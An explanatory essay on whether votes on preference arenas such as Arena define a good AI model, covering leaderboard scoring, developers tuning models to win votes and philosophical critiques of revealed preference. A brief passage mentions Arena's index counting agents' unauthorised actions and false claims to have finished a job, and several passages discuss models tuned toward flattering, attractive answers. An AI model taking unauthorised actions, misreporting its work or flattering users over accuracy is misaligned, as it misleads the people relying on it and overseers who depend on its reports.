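# Do users' votes decide what a good AI assistant is? Revealed preference, preference arenas and paternalism

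## How preference arenas work and how their scores became targets

A preference arena is a public website where people put a question to two anonymous large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and vote for the better answer. The site's operator computes a ranking from the votes. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and now sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. Much of what people ask these models for, such as advice, a draft or an explanation, has no answer key to mark the reply against.

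Economists use "revealed preference" to mean a preference inferred from what someone chooses rather than from what they say they want. Some defenders of arenas go further and hold that users' choices settle what a good assistant is. On their view, a developer who overrides those choices is being paternalistic, which means interfering with people's choices, without their consent, for their own good. Critics answer that a vote on a free website is a poor guide to what is good for the voter.

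### One comparison

Suppose a tenant opens the site and types, "My landlord is keeping my deposit. What can I do?" Two answers appear side by side, from models labeled only A and B. Answer A contains a question about which country the tenant lives in and a few short steps. Answer B fills a page, with headings and a sympathetic opening. The tenant can vote for A or B, press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models until one seems better. After the vote, the site shows the models' names.

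*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains why users write the prompts themselves: the design is meant to capture the variety that real users bring. Users compare answers instead of scoring them because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to apply the same scale. The site hides the models' names to keep a company's reputation from influencing the vote, and a keyword filter removes conversations that mention a model or its maker. The site records the conversation and the user's choice but not the reason for it, so a vote for an answer because it got the law right looks the same as a vote for it because it was kind.

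For its first three years, the ranking drew only on battles users chose to enter. Since 12 May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it has also drawn on ordinary one-model chats, a tenth of which Arena converts into battles. Arena found two biases in these new votes. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena estimates the size of each bias and removes it from the scores, much as its "style control" does for length and formatting.

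### From votes to a score

The text leaderboard held 427 models in November 2026, which makes 90,951 possible pairs. Many of those pairs can never have met, because Arena retires old models before new ones arrive. To put them all on one scale it uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Each model gets a single number, ξ, and the gap between two numbers fixes the chance that one model beats the other:

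P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ξA − ξB)))

If two models have equal numbers, each has a probability of one half of winning a vote between them. The fitting procedure finds the numbers that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena shows some pairs of models far more often than others, so the procedure described by Chiang and colleagues weights each vote in inverse proportion to the chance that the site would pick that pair.

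Published scores use a stretched version of the same scale, familiar from chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If d is A's lead in points, then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 percent of the votes that pick a winner, since 1 / (1 + 10^−0.25) is about 0.64. Leads add up, so if A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, A should beat C about 76 percent of the time, even if voters have never compared the two directly. The formula can also convert a win rate into a lead. In the early data that Chiang and colleagues published, GPT-4 Turbo won 68 percent of its battles against an older GPT-4, which by itself corresponds to a lead of about 131 points.

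Gaps at the top are now much smaller than that. In mid-October 2026 the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026) reported Google's Gemini 4 Argon in first place with 1,525 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in second with 1,507. With an 18-point lead, about 53 in 100 voters who had a preference between the two would pick the leader. On 22 November Arena (2026) had a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 1,527 and Argon at 1,520. A seven-point lead lowers the leader's share to 51 percent. IT之家's weekly table of the rankings, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), lists margins of error of ±10 and ±5 points, so the votes do not show which of the two is ahead.

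The score is also relative. Adding 500 points to every model's score would change no prediction, so a score of 1,527 shows how a model compares with other models but not whether its answers were good enough to act on. Voters can make that judgement by pressing "both are bad", but the scale cannot represent it. A ranking applies only to the kind of prompt it is based on. In the October tables, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked second for web development and outside the top ten for text.

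### From research project to company

Chatbot Arena began collecting votes in April 2023 and had about 240,000 from some 90,000 people by January 2024. Its founders incorporated it in April 2025, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The company, then called LMArena, had no settled business model when it announced the change, but it expected AI companies to want its evaluations. It began selling them in September 2025. In January 2026, when it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers using its evaluations to improve their models. Later that month it shortened its name to Arena. In June its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, over 10 million monthly visitors and revenue running at $100 million a year in *$100M in eight months*. The Next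 Web adds that this revenue depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring. Arena's paying customers include companies whose models are ranked by the votes of unpaid visitors.

### Describing, choosing and training

The simplest use of the votes is to describe what people like. LMArena wrote in June 2025 that its leaderboard exists "to show which AI models people genuinely prefer". For that purpose, the votes need to be sincere and the voters need to resemble the people whose preferences are being described, but developers don't need to change their models in response.

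Developers also use votes to choose what to release. Arena lets them enter unreleased models under codenames, and by April 2025 it had run more than 300 such tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, for example, appeared as "Nano-Banana" before its release. In its post, LMArena says private testing helps companies "experiment and learn about what to release publicly".

Choosing this way tends to inflate the winner's score. Suppose a developer enters ten variants of equal quality, each with the ±9-point margin that Argon had in October. If that margin is a 95 percent interval, the highest-scoring variant will on average score about 7 points too high, which equals the gap between first and second place in November. Votes cast after release gradually reduce this error, but they don't change which variant was released. Where the variants really differ, in tone for instance, the public gets the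 one that voters liked.

Training goes further, because it alters the model. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer first trains a second model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then adjusts the assistant to produce answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. Whatever tends to win votes becomes more frequent, whether that is accuracy, warmth or neat headings. The arena score, or a stand-in for it, has then become an optimisation target, meaning a measure that a developer sets up training or model selection to increase. LMArena wrote that it shares a percentage of its data with model providers to help them improve, and told its users that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained". LMArena sells evaluations, so it has some interest in making this claim, but two episodes from April 2025 provide outside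 support for it.

The better known concerns Meta, which that month released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download. Its announcement gave one of them, Maverick, an arena score of 1,417, good for second place. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. Within days LMArena explained that Meta had customised this version for human preference and should have made that clearer, published a large sample of its battles, and tightened its rules. Readers of the sample found long, chatty answers with a great many emoji. When LMArena tested the version that people could actually download, it came in 32nd. (Arena now lists it 260th, but a year and a half of newer models accounts for much of that fall.)

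Two Meta models with the same name ranked about thirty places apart, and voters favored the one Meta had tuned for preference. The episode does not show whose preference data Meta used, or how much of the gap came from style rather than substance.

The other piece of evidence is an experiment by researchers at Cohere, a company that builds its own language models, and several universities. It was part of a critique of the leaderboard, in which they also counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested before Llama 4's release. To measure how much arena data helps, they trained three copies of a small model, with arena data making up none, 30 percent or 70 percent of the training mix. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena, with an AI judge in place of human voters. Against a common opponent, the copy without arena data won 23.5 percent of comparisons,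 the 30 percent copy 42.7 percent and the 70 percent copy 49.9 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law to physics, the copies with arena data did no better than the one without, and if anything slightly worse.

LMArena objected that a fixed test with an automated judge is not the arena. The objection is fair but limited. The experiment does not show how many points the same training would earn from human voters. It also does not separate learning what voters like from learning what they ask, and practice on the kinds of questions people ask is useful even though a multiple-choice exam would hardly measure it. The experiment does show that training on arena data can make a model much better at arena-style comparisons while its exam knowledge stays the same, so a higher arena score does not prove that the model has improved in general.

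LMArena's defence against gaming is that around 70 percent of each month's prompts are new, which prevents models from memorising the test. This does much less to stop a developer who learns the voters' taste, because a model trained to answer in a style they like can use it on new prompts too.

Arena defends such learning. LMArena wrote that when testing and data help models optimise for the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing", and Angelopoulos compares voting on the site to democracy, a way for users to guide AI towards their values. But Arena has also begun to publish rankings that rely less on votes. Since June 2026, its leaderboard for agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) has tracked signals such as retries and whether users download the files a model produces. In October it launched an "Alignment Index", which counts failures such as unauthorised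 actions and false claims to have finished a job.

The votes have limits, but they predict fairly precisely which of two answers a crowd of visitors will pick, and developers have shown that they can design models to win them. Do the votes also show what an assistant should be?

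## The argument that users' choices decide what a good assistant is

On a 2024 conference slide about improving evaluations for language models, Chiang and colleagues, the founders of Chatbot Arena, called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". An end-to-end metric measures the whole product as the user experiences it, whereas an exam score measures one skill. In the slide's example of a vote, a user asks a question, judges one answer a "wrong interpretation" and the other "Correct, well organized", and clicks "B is better!"

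The company's later statements are similar. In 2025 LMArena told its users "You decide" and wrote that a model "just has to be better, in the eyes of the community". In its January 2026 funding announcement, LMArena (2026) quoted Angelopoulos as saying that measuring "the real utility of AI" means putting it "in the hands of real users".

Angelopoulos has also argued against giving experts the last word. He thinks the world is moving away from experts as the final judges of everything and that people without a doctorate can have valuable opinions, according to a ZDNet Korea article about Hind's *Gaming the Arena* (2025), a study of how arenas turn evaluation into a contest for attention. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a podcast interview with the company's founders, covers the same theme under the heading "Why expert-only benchmarks are no longer enough".

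An earlier interview, Latent Space's *In the Arena* from 2024, shows some of the reasoning. A host said he had expected the founders to adjust scores for length and formatting by default. One founder replied that doing so means "introducing your opinion", and asked, "why should our opinion be the one?" The speakers then discussed putting the matter to a vote, and one countered, "No opinion is an opinion." Leaving scores unadjusted is also a choice, because it lets length and formatting count.

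These statements mix at least four claims, and someone can hold one without the others.

| Claim | What it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Users' choices are the best available evidence of what serves them | Users regularly choosing answers that serve them worse |
| Constitutive | A good assistant simply is one that users choose | A bad assistant that users choose |
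| Procedural | Users have a right to decide, whether or not they decide well | Someone else having a stronger claim to decide |
| Comparative | Votes are imperfect but beat fixed tests, paid raters and the developer's own taste | A better alternative |

It is easy to move from treating votes as evidence of user satisfaction to treating them as the standard for judging models. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image-generating models, describes arena voting as "the closest proxy to real-world user satisfaction" and then as the "gold standard" for comparing models overall. The second claim is stronger, because people check other measures against a gold standard, while a proxy can itself be wrong.

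### Mill and the sovereign consumer

The evidential claim is much older than AI. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society should leave people alone in matters that concern only themselves, partly because outsiders who interfere will probably do it badly. On their own feelings and circumstances, he wrote, the most ordinary man or woman has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's. He also argued that a person's own way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode", a reason that doesn't depend on people choosing well and is close to the procedural claim.

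Economists developed a similar principle for markets. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that consumption is the sole purpose of production. In the 1930s the economist William Hutt popularised the term "consumer sovereignty" for the idea that consumers' choices should determine what firms produce. Ludwig von Mises compared every penny spent to a ballot paper, much as Angelopoulos compares votes on his site to democracy. But an arena voter gives up almost nothing, unlike a shopper who spends a penny, and this difference matters when inferring preferences from choices, as Paul Samuelson did.

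Mill's argument from knowledge is also limited, because it covers little beyond a person's own feelings and circumstances. The tenant with the withheld deposit knows what the landlord did, how badly they need the money and whether they can face a quarrel, but they asked the assistant because they don't know tenancy law. Mill dealt with this problem in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), where he accepted the consumer as a competent judge of goods only with many exceptions. One was education: "The uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation." People who ask an assistant to explain something new are often in the same position when they judge its answer.

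### Better than the alternatives

The comparative claim is the most modest. Pointing out flaws in the votes does not refute it, because a critic also has to name something better than the votes.

In the Latent Space interview, the founders argued that fixed tests can't cover everything a language model might write. Even fifty tests for fifty skills could miss much of what people use the models for. Tests also become less useful over time. ZDNet Korea reports that AI scores on GPQA, an expert-level exam, rose from 31 percent in 2023 to 87 percent in 2025. Midha (2025), in *Investing in LMArena*, complains of contamination, in which a model can score well because the test questions were in its training data.

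Ion Stoica, one of LMArena's founders, recalls that he also asked experts to evaluate models and that almost all of them said they had no time. LMArena argues that its votes are better than those of paid raters because its voters are unpaid and act out of "genuine interest", and that its visitors include specialists "you can't hire through labeling firms". An unpaid voter has no reason to rush through a quota, but a developer can pay a housing lawyer to spend an hour checking the advice about the deposit, and few visitors will do that for nothing.

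That leaves the developer's own judgement. Midha writes that no enterprise will bet its business on systems "evaluated by their own creators". He is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invested in LMArena, so he has a stake in the answer, but the conflict of interest he describes is real. Even critics of the site see value in an outside check. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the critique that counted Meta's private variants, still calls the arena "a critical platform for live, community-driven LLM evaluation".

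So the comparative claim is plausible for some questions, such as which of two emails people would rather send, but much weaker for questions that have correct answers. In 2024 the founders said they did not consider their benchmark "uniformly better than all other benchmarks", and they agreed that a fixed test can establish whether a model is good at historical facts. A developer could accept the comparative claim and still use votes to choose the tone of legal advice and a lawyer's test to check the law.

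Some evaluations fall between an open vote and an expert's exam. Alibaba runs an arena for image models that, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era*, draws votes from more than 200 evaluators with different professional backgrounds. They compare images without knowing which models made them, as on LMArena, but they judge named qualities such as subject accuracy and adherence to a style. Their votes therefore give the developer some idea of why an image won.

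### The doctor whom patients like

The strongest version of the argument is the constitutive claim that a good assistant simply is one that users choose. If this is true, users as a group cannot be wrong about which assistant is good, just as a club cannot be wrong about who its elected president is.

A woman with chest pain caused by a heart problem sees two doctors. One listens warmly, tells her it is heartburn and sends her home with antacids. The other is brusque and orders a heart test. She prefers the warm doctor, and so do most of his patients. If patients' choices made a doctor good, he would be the better doctor until his patients found out about his mistake, and the mistake would count against him only because they stopped preferring him. Most people would say he was already a bad doctor when he sent her home.

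A defender can amend the claim so that only informed preference counts, meaning what the patient would choose if she knew the relevant facts. The amended claim gives the right verdict, since she would then choose the brusque doctor. But her informed choice depends on the state of her heart, and her actual choice is only evidence of that informed choice, so the defender has returned to the evidential claim.

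Another difficulty is that people sometimes choose a response because they think it meets a standard, and they can be wrong about that. The patient preferred the warm doctor partly because she thought he was right, not the other way around. The voter on the founders' slide clicks on B because it is "Correct, well organized". Socrates raises the same puzzle in Plato's *Euthyphro* when he asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

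Many models in the arena are fixed versions, but *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that the people judging them have become more demanding. If users' choices constitute quality, these rising standards can make an assistant worse at its job even when its answers stay the same. That makes sense for some products, since a phone that delighted people in 2010 is a poor phone now. It makes no sense for a question like whether the landlord must return the deposit within thirty days, because the correct answer doesn't depend on users' standards.

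The constitutive claim is more plausible when the purpose of a task is to please the user. If someone asks for a birthday poem and prefers one of two drafts, "better" may mean little more than that the user prefers it, or that the person with the birthday does. But assistants also give medical and legal advice, which is meant to do more than please the user.

### Norms for the role

A defender might say that the doctor is an unfair example, because medicine's purpose is health, which doesn't depend on patients' tastes, and a general-purpose assistant has no single purpose of that kind. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) offer a standard that would take the place of such a purpose. They argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an assistant should be held to the norms of its role, as doctors and lawyers are.

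They criticise what they call the "preferentist" approach to AI, which treats human preferences as the basic thing for a system to satisfy. They argue that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from their values and reasons. Preferences also change as people learn and vary with context, so telling a system to satisfy them often doesn't settle what it should do. Even when it does, the preference may be one that nobody should help with, such as a wish to frighten a neighbour. They conclude that AI systems should meet "normative standards appropriate to their social roles", and that everyone with a stake in a role should negotiate and agree on its standards.

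In the tenant example, suppose voters reliably prefer the full page with the sympathetic opening to the short answer that asks which country the tenant lives in. Tenancy law differs from country to country, so a human adviser who skipped the question would be doing the job badly even if clients enjoyed the conversation more. The reason for asking comes from the norm of the adviser's role rather than from the vote count.

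Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think matching people's preferences is reasonable for systems with a narrow task, where people are willing to trade the relevant considerations off against each other and combine them into a single score. They object to extending this approach to an assistant that people use for everything.

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues reach a similar position in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). They want assistants to respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, under principles that come from "fair deliberation at the societal level". But they also define an assistant as something that acts on a user's behalf "in line with the user's expectations". What users want is therefore a large part of the role, and an assistant that ignored it would fail by the role's own standards.

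The defender's best reply is that someone still has to decide what the norms are. Medicine's professional standards took centuries to develop, and AI assistants have no comparable code. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves ask whose judgements should count when people disagree about a norm. They give a contractualist answer, that the right norms are those that people with different interests could agree to. Until there is such an agreement, employees of the company that sells an assistant will write most of its norms. The founder's question, "why should our opinion be the one?", applies to those employees too, and millions of votes can look like a better authority than a policy team's document.

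This reply is partly right. People have to set the norms, and it would be strange to leave out those who use the product. But an arena vote is a poor way to set them. The tenant votes on which of two answers they prefer, not on whether assistants should find out the country before giving legal advice. A tenant who voted for the soothing answer might well support that rule, just as a driver who speeds may support the speed limit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related criticism of current training methods, which they say confuse people's judgements about a particular norm with their preferences all things considered. Other people affected by the answers also have no vote. If an assistant tells tenants to stop paying rent where that is illegal, landlords have a legitimate complaint, and so do the courts that have to deal with the results.

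### A right to decide

A defender who says that users should write the norms has moved to the procedural claim. Evidence of bad voting counts against the other three claims but not this one. Citizens who know little about economics keep their right to vote, and readers are free to buy bad novels. LMArena writes that "everyone should have the ability to contribute to AI progress" and says of voting, "Everyone votes differently, and that's okay!" The charge of paternalism gets much of its force from the procedural claim, because if the decision belongs to the user, a developer who overrides it wrongs the user even when the result is a better answer.

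People have a strong claim to choose an assistant for themselves, including a flattering one. But an arena vote also affects others, because developers use the totals to shape models that other people will use. If enough voters like long, sympathetic answers and a developer tunes its model accordingly, the next tenant may get a page of sympathy when they wanted three steps. The first tenant's right over their own affairs cannot justify that effect on someone else.

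Democracy can justify binding a minority to the majority's choice, but it usually relies on a defined electorate, equal votes and a public understanding of what the vote is about. The arena's voters are whoever turns up, and each compares answers to questions that only they have asked. In the Latent Space interview, one of the founders said they did not claim to represent the world: "We represent the people that come and vote."

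Personalisation would fit the procedural claim better, because each person's choices would govern that person's assistant, which a single public ranking cannot achieve however many people vote. The founders discussed personalised leaderboards in their 2025 interview with Midha, and a developer could go further by letting each user set the length and tone of answers.

### The evidential argument in five premises

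If users' choices don't define a good assistant, and users' rights don't extend to deciding what others get, the case for tuning models toward votes rests mostly on the votes being good evidence. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Users know what they want an answer for.
2. When users vote blind on answers to their own prompts, their votes express those purposes.
3. The answer a user votes for is usually the one that serves that user better.
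4. Pooling many votes preserves this, so a model with a higher score usually serves users better.
5. Tuning a model toward the pooled votes makes it serve users better.

Therefore a developer who wants to serve users should tune its models toward their votes.

Premise 1, Mill's point that people know their own circumstances, is the safest of the five, but it has exceptions. The tenant may know that they want the deposit back but not that the deadline for making a claim is Friday, so their question is incomplete. People also sometimes find out what they want only by reading the answers, as one would expect if Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right that people construct preferences as they go.

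The site's design supports premise 2, since voters bring their own questions and don't see the models' names until they vote. LMArena also tells visitors not to feel pressure to vote when they are unsure. One objection to this premise is that voters lose nothing by choosing the wrong answer. They may therefore vote after a glance at the headings, or out of impatience to see which models wrote the answers, rather than according to the purpose that brought them to the site.

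Most of the difficulties are with premise 3. Even a sincere and careful vote shows only which answer seemed better, but the defender needs it to show which was better for the user. One objection is that voters are uninformed. The tenant can know exactly what they want but lack the background to see which answer would achieve it. Another is that voters cannot check correctness. An invented deadline looks just like a real one, so an intelligent voter who can't look them up has to choose on other grounds. The user on the founders' slide already knows which answer is correct, so the slide doesn't address this problem. Evidence of regret also bears on premise 3, because the tenant votes before writing to the landlord and may judge the answers differently once the landlord has replied.

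Premise 4 can fail even if every vote is right for the person who cast it. When people disagree because they need different things, a single ranking gives the minority a model that suits somebody else. Pooling votes also doesn't correct every kind of mistake. Mistakes in different directions tend to cancel out, but mistakes that most voters share, such as trusting an answer because it sounds confident, remain. Adding more votes then makes the mistaken result look more certain.

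Premise 5 adds a claim about intervention. A thermometer is good evidence of how warm a room is, but holding a match to it raises the reading without heating the room. Votes might likewise be good evidence about models whose developers ignored them, but worse evidence about models tuned to win them. Meta's chatty version of Llama 4 gives some reason to worry that this happens.

How much tuning is safe depends on premise 3. If the winning answer were always the one that served the voter better, a developer could win more of a user's votes only by serving that user better. The weaker the connection between votes and usefulness, the more votes a developer can gain by making answers more attractive without making them more useful.

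## Whether a vote that costs nothing reveals a preference

Economists who infer a preference from a choice usually have a purchase in mind. The shopper has limited money, could buy something else and bears the consequences of the choice. An arena voter clicks on one of two answers already on the screen, pays nothing and keeps both. Yet the case for tuning models toward votes depends on those clicks expressing what users want, and usually also on their identifying the answer that serves users better.

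### Samuelson and the weak axiom

The idea of revealed preference goes back to a 1938 paper by the American economist Paul Samuelson. Economists at the time explained purchases by "utility", roughly the satisfaction a purchase brings, which nobody knew how to measure. Samuelson wanted to derive the laws of demand from purchases alone. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) quotes his aim as "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis".

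Paul Samuelson based his theory of consumer choice on a consistency rule now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. A person reveals a preference for x over y by choosing x when they could also have afforded y. Under the weak axiom, someone who has revealed a preference for x over y never reveals one for y over x.

A choice reveals a preference only over options the chooser could have had and turned down. Suppose a café sells soup and sandwiches at £6 each, and a customer with £6 buys the soup. She has revealed a preference for soup over a sandwich. If she comes back the next day with £6 and buys a sandwich at the same prices, she breaks the axiom. If the soup has gone up to £8, she can buy the sandwich without breaking it, because she can no longer afford the soup.

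The weak axiom covers two options at a time. The encyclopedia entry *Revealed Preference* sets out a stronger version that also covers chains of choices. If someone reveals a preference for soup over a sandwich and for a sandwich over salad, they must never choose salad over soup. In 1950 the economist Hendrik Houthakker showed that a consumer who obeys the stronger rule behaves as if they ranked every option in a single order and picked the highest one they could afford. His result doesn't establish whether the consumer has such a ranking in mind.

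Arena voters hardly ever get the chance to break either rule. Each prompt produces two new answers, so the same person seldom compares the same pair twice. A single choice is consistent with any ranking that puts the chosen answer above the other. Arena votes therefore can't pass or fail the one test that Samuelson's theory provides.

Beck separates Samuelson's research programme from two philosophical claims that people also call revealed preference theory: that choices are the only evidence economists should use, and that a preference simply is a pattern in someone's choices. If the second claim is true, votes reveal preferences by definition, because "she prefers B" just means that she picks B. LMArena's statement that its leaderboard shows what people "genuinely prefer" would then be safe from criticism, but it would give a developer no reason to think that the answers people pick do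 them any good.

People who build AI systems have adopted some of economists' assumptions. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists two behind training on human feedback: that people have preferences, and that these can be expressed as numbers.

### What a choice leaves out

The economist Amartya Sen objected that a choice does not show the reason for it, in a debate that *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* surveys. In one of his examples, a polite dinner guest takes nothing from a fruit bowl when one apple is left, but takes an apple when there are two. Her choices break the weak axiom of revealed preference because she picks nothing over an apple in the first case and reverses that choice in the second. An observer would have to know about table manners, and not only her choices, to see that she is behaving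 sensibly.

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, complained more broadly that economists give each person a single preference ordering and expect it to represent the person's interests, their welfare, their view of what ought to happen and their actual choices. Someone who had no use for the differences between these "must be a bit of a fool", Sen wrote (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). He was especially interested in what he called commitment. A person may not be upset by the torture of strangers and still think it wrong and act to stop it, even if that leaves them worse off. According to the extracts in *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), Sen thought that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

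Arena voters can act from commitment too, and LMArena encourages this by inviting visitors to contribute to AI progress. For example, a nurse who asks about a drug dose might get one blunt answer and one full of warnings. The blunt answer is more useful to her, but she votes for the other because she thinks the public should get the warnings. Her vote is sincere and considered, but it is better evidence of what she thinks an assistant should tell people than of what serves her, which it shows poorly. It counts the same in the score as a vote from someone who found the warnings useful.

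To infer a preference from a choice, observers also need to know what the chooser believed. Beck borrows an example in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado cream. Someone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi would predict Sam's next meal badly. Similarly, if a tenant votes for a letter to the landlord without realizing that it cites an invented law, the vote shows a preference for a letter that cites a real one.

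Daniel Hausman, an American philosopher of economics, accepts these points and still thinks choices can be useful evidence. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, grant that people's preferences are not always self-interested and can rest on false beliefs, so that getting what one prefers is not the same as being well off. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out the conditions under which Hausman would nevertheless treat a choice as evidence of well-being:

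- the person has true beliefs about what the options are;
- the person is a competent judge of what is good for them;
- the person is choosing for their own benefit.

Hersch gives the example of a woman who drinks something that contains arsenic. She may not know what is in it. She may know, but be in such distress that she misjudges whether death would be good for her. Or she may know and drink it to convince the authorities that the water supply of millions of people is poisoned. In all three cases, her choice fails to show that the drink was good for her.

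To tell when preferences are good evidence of welfare, Hausman relies on what he calls platitudes, such as the claim that enjoyment makes a life go better and illness makes it go worse. He thinks people can apply these without first settling on a theory of well-being. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, Hausman (2012) concludes that there is "little reason to satisfy preferences" when they are not good evidence of welfare.

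Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that Hausman has not shown even self-interested preferences to be reliable enough to count as good evidence. Defenders of arenas likewise have to show that votes are reliable, and they have to do so separately for different kinds of question. The tenant is probably a reliable judge of which draft letter sounds more like them, but not of which one the landlord is legally obliged to take seriously.

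### Buying lunch and voting for an answer

None of Hausman's conditions requires a choice to be costly. People can choose well when nothing is at stake, and they often buy expensive things they don't need. Cost matters because it gives the chooser a reason to learn about the options and think about their own interests, which gives an observer some reason to believe the conditions hold.

An arena voter is in one respect better informed than the café customer, who usually orders before tasting anything. The voter can read both answers in full before choosing, and so knows as much about them as reading can reveal.

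In Code Arena, two hidden models each build a website from a user's prompt, and the user can try both sites before voting. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,858 of these comparisons for *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, a paper whose authors include Angelopoulos and two other founders of Arena. To keep the quality high, they dropped ties and kept only votes from users who had spent between one and ten minutes with the sites. An AI judge given only the code predicted users' votes correctly 65.6 percent of the time. This rose to 69.1 percent when the judge also had a record of an AI agent clicking through the sites, which suggests that users were responding partly to how the sites worked, though a second AI judge showed no clear gain. The researchers also point out that people may prefer the look of a site that doesn't work.

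Voting looks much less like buying once the choice is made. A café customer who orders soup gets soup and goes without the sandwich. A tenant comparing two draft letters from an arena can vote for answer A and still send the letter from answer B, because the vote changes only a public score and perhaps a future model.

Voters in a preference arena give nothing up when they choose an answer, which matters more than the fact that voting is free. A free choice can still mean giving up an alternative. Someone who picks a film on a subscription service pays nothing extra for it but spends two hours that could have gone to another film. An arena voter has already spent the time it takes to read the answers, and can vote for A without losing B.

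The tenant may be harmed if the advice is wrong, but the harm comes from the answer they act on, whichever one they voted for. Many prompts have no consequences for the user. A visitor who types in a riddle to see which model gets it right is no better or worse off whichever answer they pick, yet the ranking gives that vote the same weight as the tenant's vote on the deposit question.

### What people do with a free vote

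Political scientists have studied a similar situation in elections for decades, because one citizen's vote almost never decides the result. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the American economist Anthony Downs argued that this gives most citizens little reason to become well informed. Suppose the better candidate would be worth £10,000 to a voter who has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the result. The voter's expected gain from finding out which candidate is better is at most a tenth of a penny, which is less than a minute of reading time is worth. Economists call it rational ignorance when people stay uninformed because learning more isn't worth the effort.

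Downs's argument fits the arena only in part. Unlike a citizen who would have to study manifestos, the tenant has to read the answers anyway to learn how to get the deposit back. But they have no reason to do further work for the sake of the vote, such as looking up the law that answer B cites when they have already decided to follow answer A. So the argument predicts that voters will read only about as closely as their own purpose requires, not that they will vote at random. People who want to save effort tend to use whatever is easy to see, which on a page of text includes length, headings and a confident tone.

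In *Democracy and Decision* (1993), the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky argued instead that voters are free to use the ballot to express support for something, much as fans cheer at a match without expecting to change the score. A shopper who picks one thing gives up the other, but a voter who picks one candidate gives up almost nothing, because a single vote is very unlikely to change who wins. For example, someone may vote for a tax to help the poor and never give the same sum to charity.

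On an arena, a student might ask for help with an essay and receive a patient explanation from one model and a finished essay from the other. Voting for the explanation feels right, and the student gives up nothing by doing so because they can still hand in the finished essay. The vote is then a poor guide to which response the student will use, but it arguably reflects what they think an assistant should be like better than their behaviour does.

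Expressive votes may therefore support the defence of arenas in some cases, because voters face less of the temptation that affects ordinary use. But these votes can also do harm, since a voter can reward an answer for taking their side in a political argument, or for praising their poem, without having to rely on it. Brennan and Lomasky's theory shows that a vote with no consequences for the voter can differ from what that person would choose if there were consequences, but it doesn't establish whether the difference is an improvement.

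### Answers without a preference behind them

Both theories assume that the voter has a view to act on, but sometimes people have none. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same survey question at different times were only weakly correlated. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and had answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

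Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, looked for non-attitudes in the human judgements used to train and study AI models. They used two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale, not Arena votes. In PRISM, people rated replies from language models, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers picked these datasets because the same person had sometimes rated the same thing, or nearly the same thing, more than once, so they could compare those ratings. Most preference data, including arena votes, rarely allow this comparison.

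They first used software to find pairs of items with similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. By this measure 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM were inconsistent, or about 20 percent, and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms, or about 36 percent. (They also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56 percent of their own pairs. That sits oddly with the overall 20 percent, and probably means that many raters had only a pair or two.)

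Then they examined 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater had given different scores to identical exchanges. One rater had scored a model's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed 25 of the 44 cases, or 57 percent, as non-attitudes. Another 14 were what psychologists call constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For instance, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. The same person could find that reply balanced at first and evasive later.

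The 57 percent is a share of cases that the researchers had already selected because the scores disagreed, so it does not mean that over half of all ratings lack a preference behind them. The classification also depended largely on the content. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a large swing in scores as a non-attitude when the exchange gives people nothing to have a view about, so it is unsurprising that they put every inconsistency about generic content in that class.

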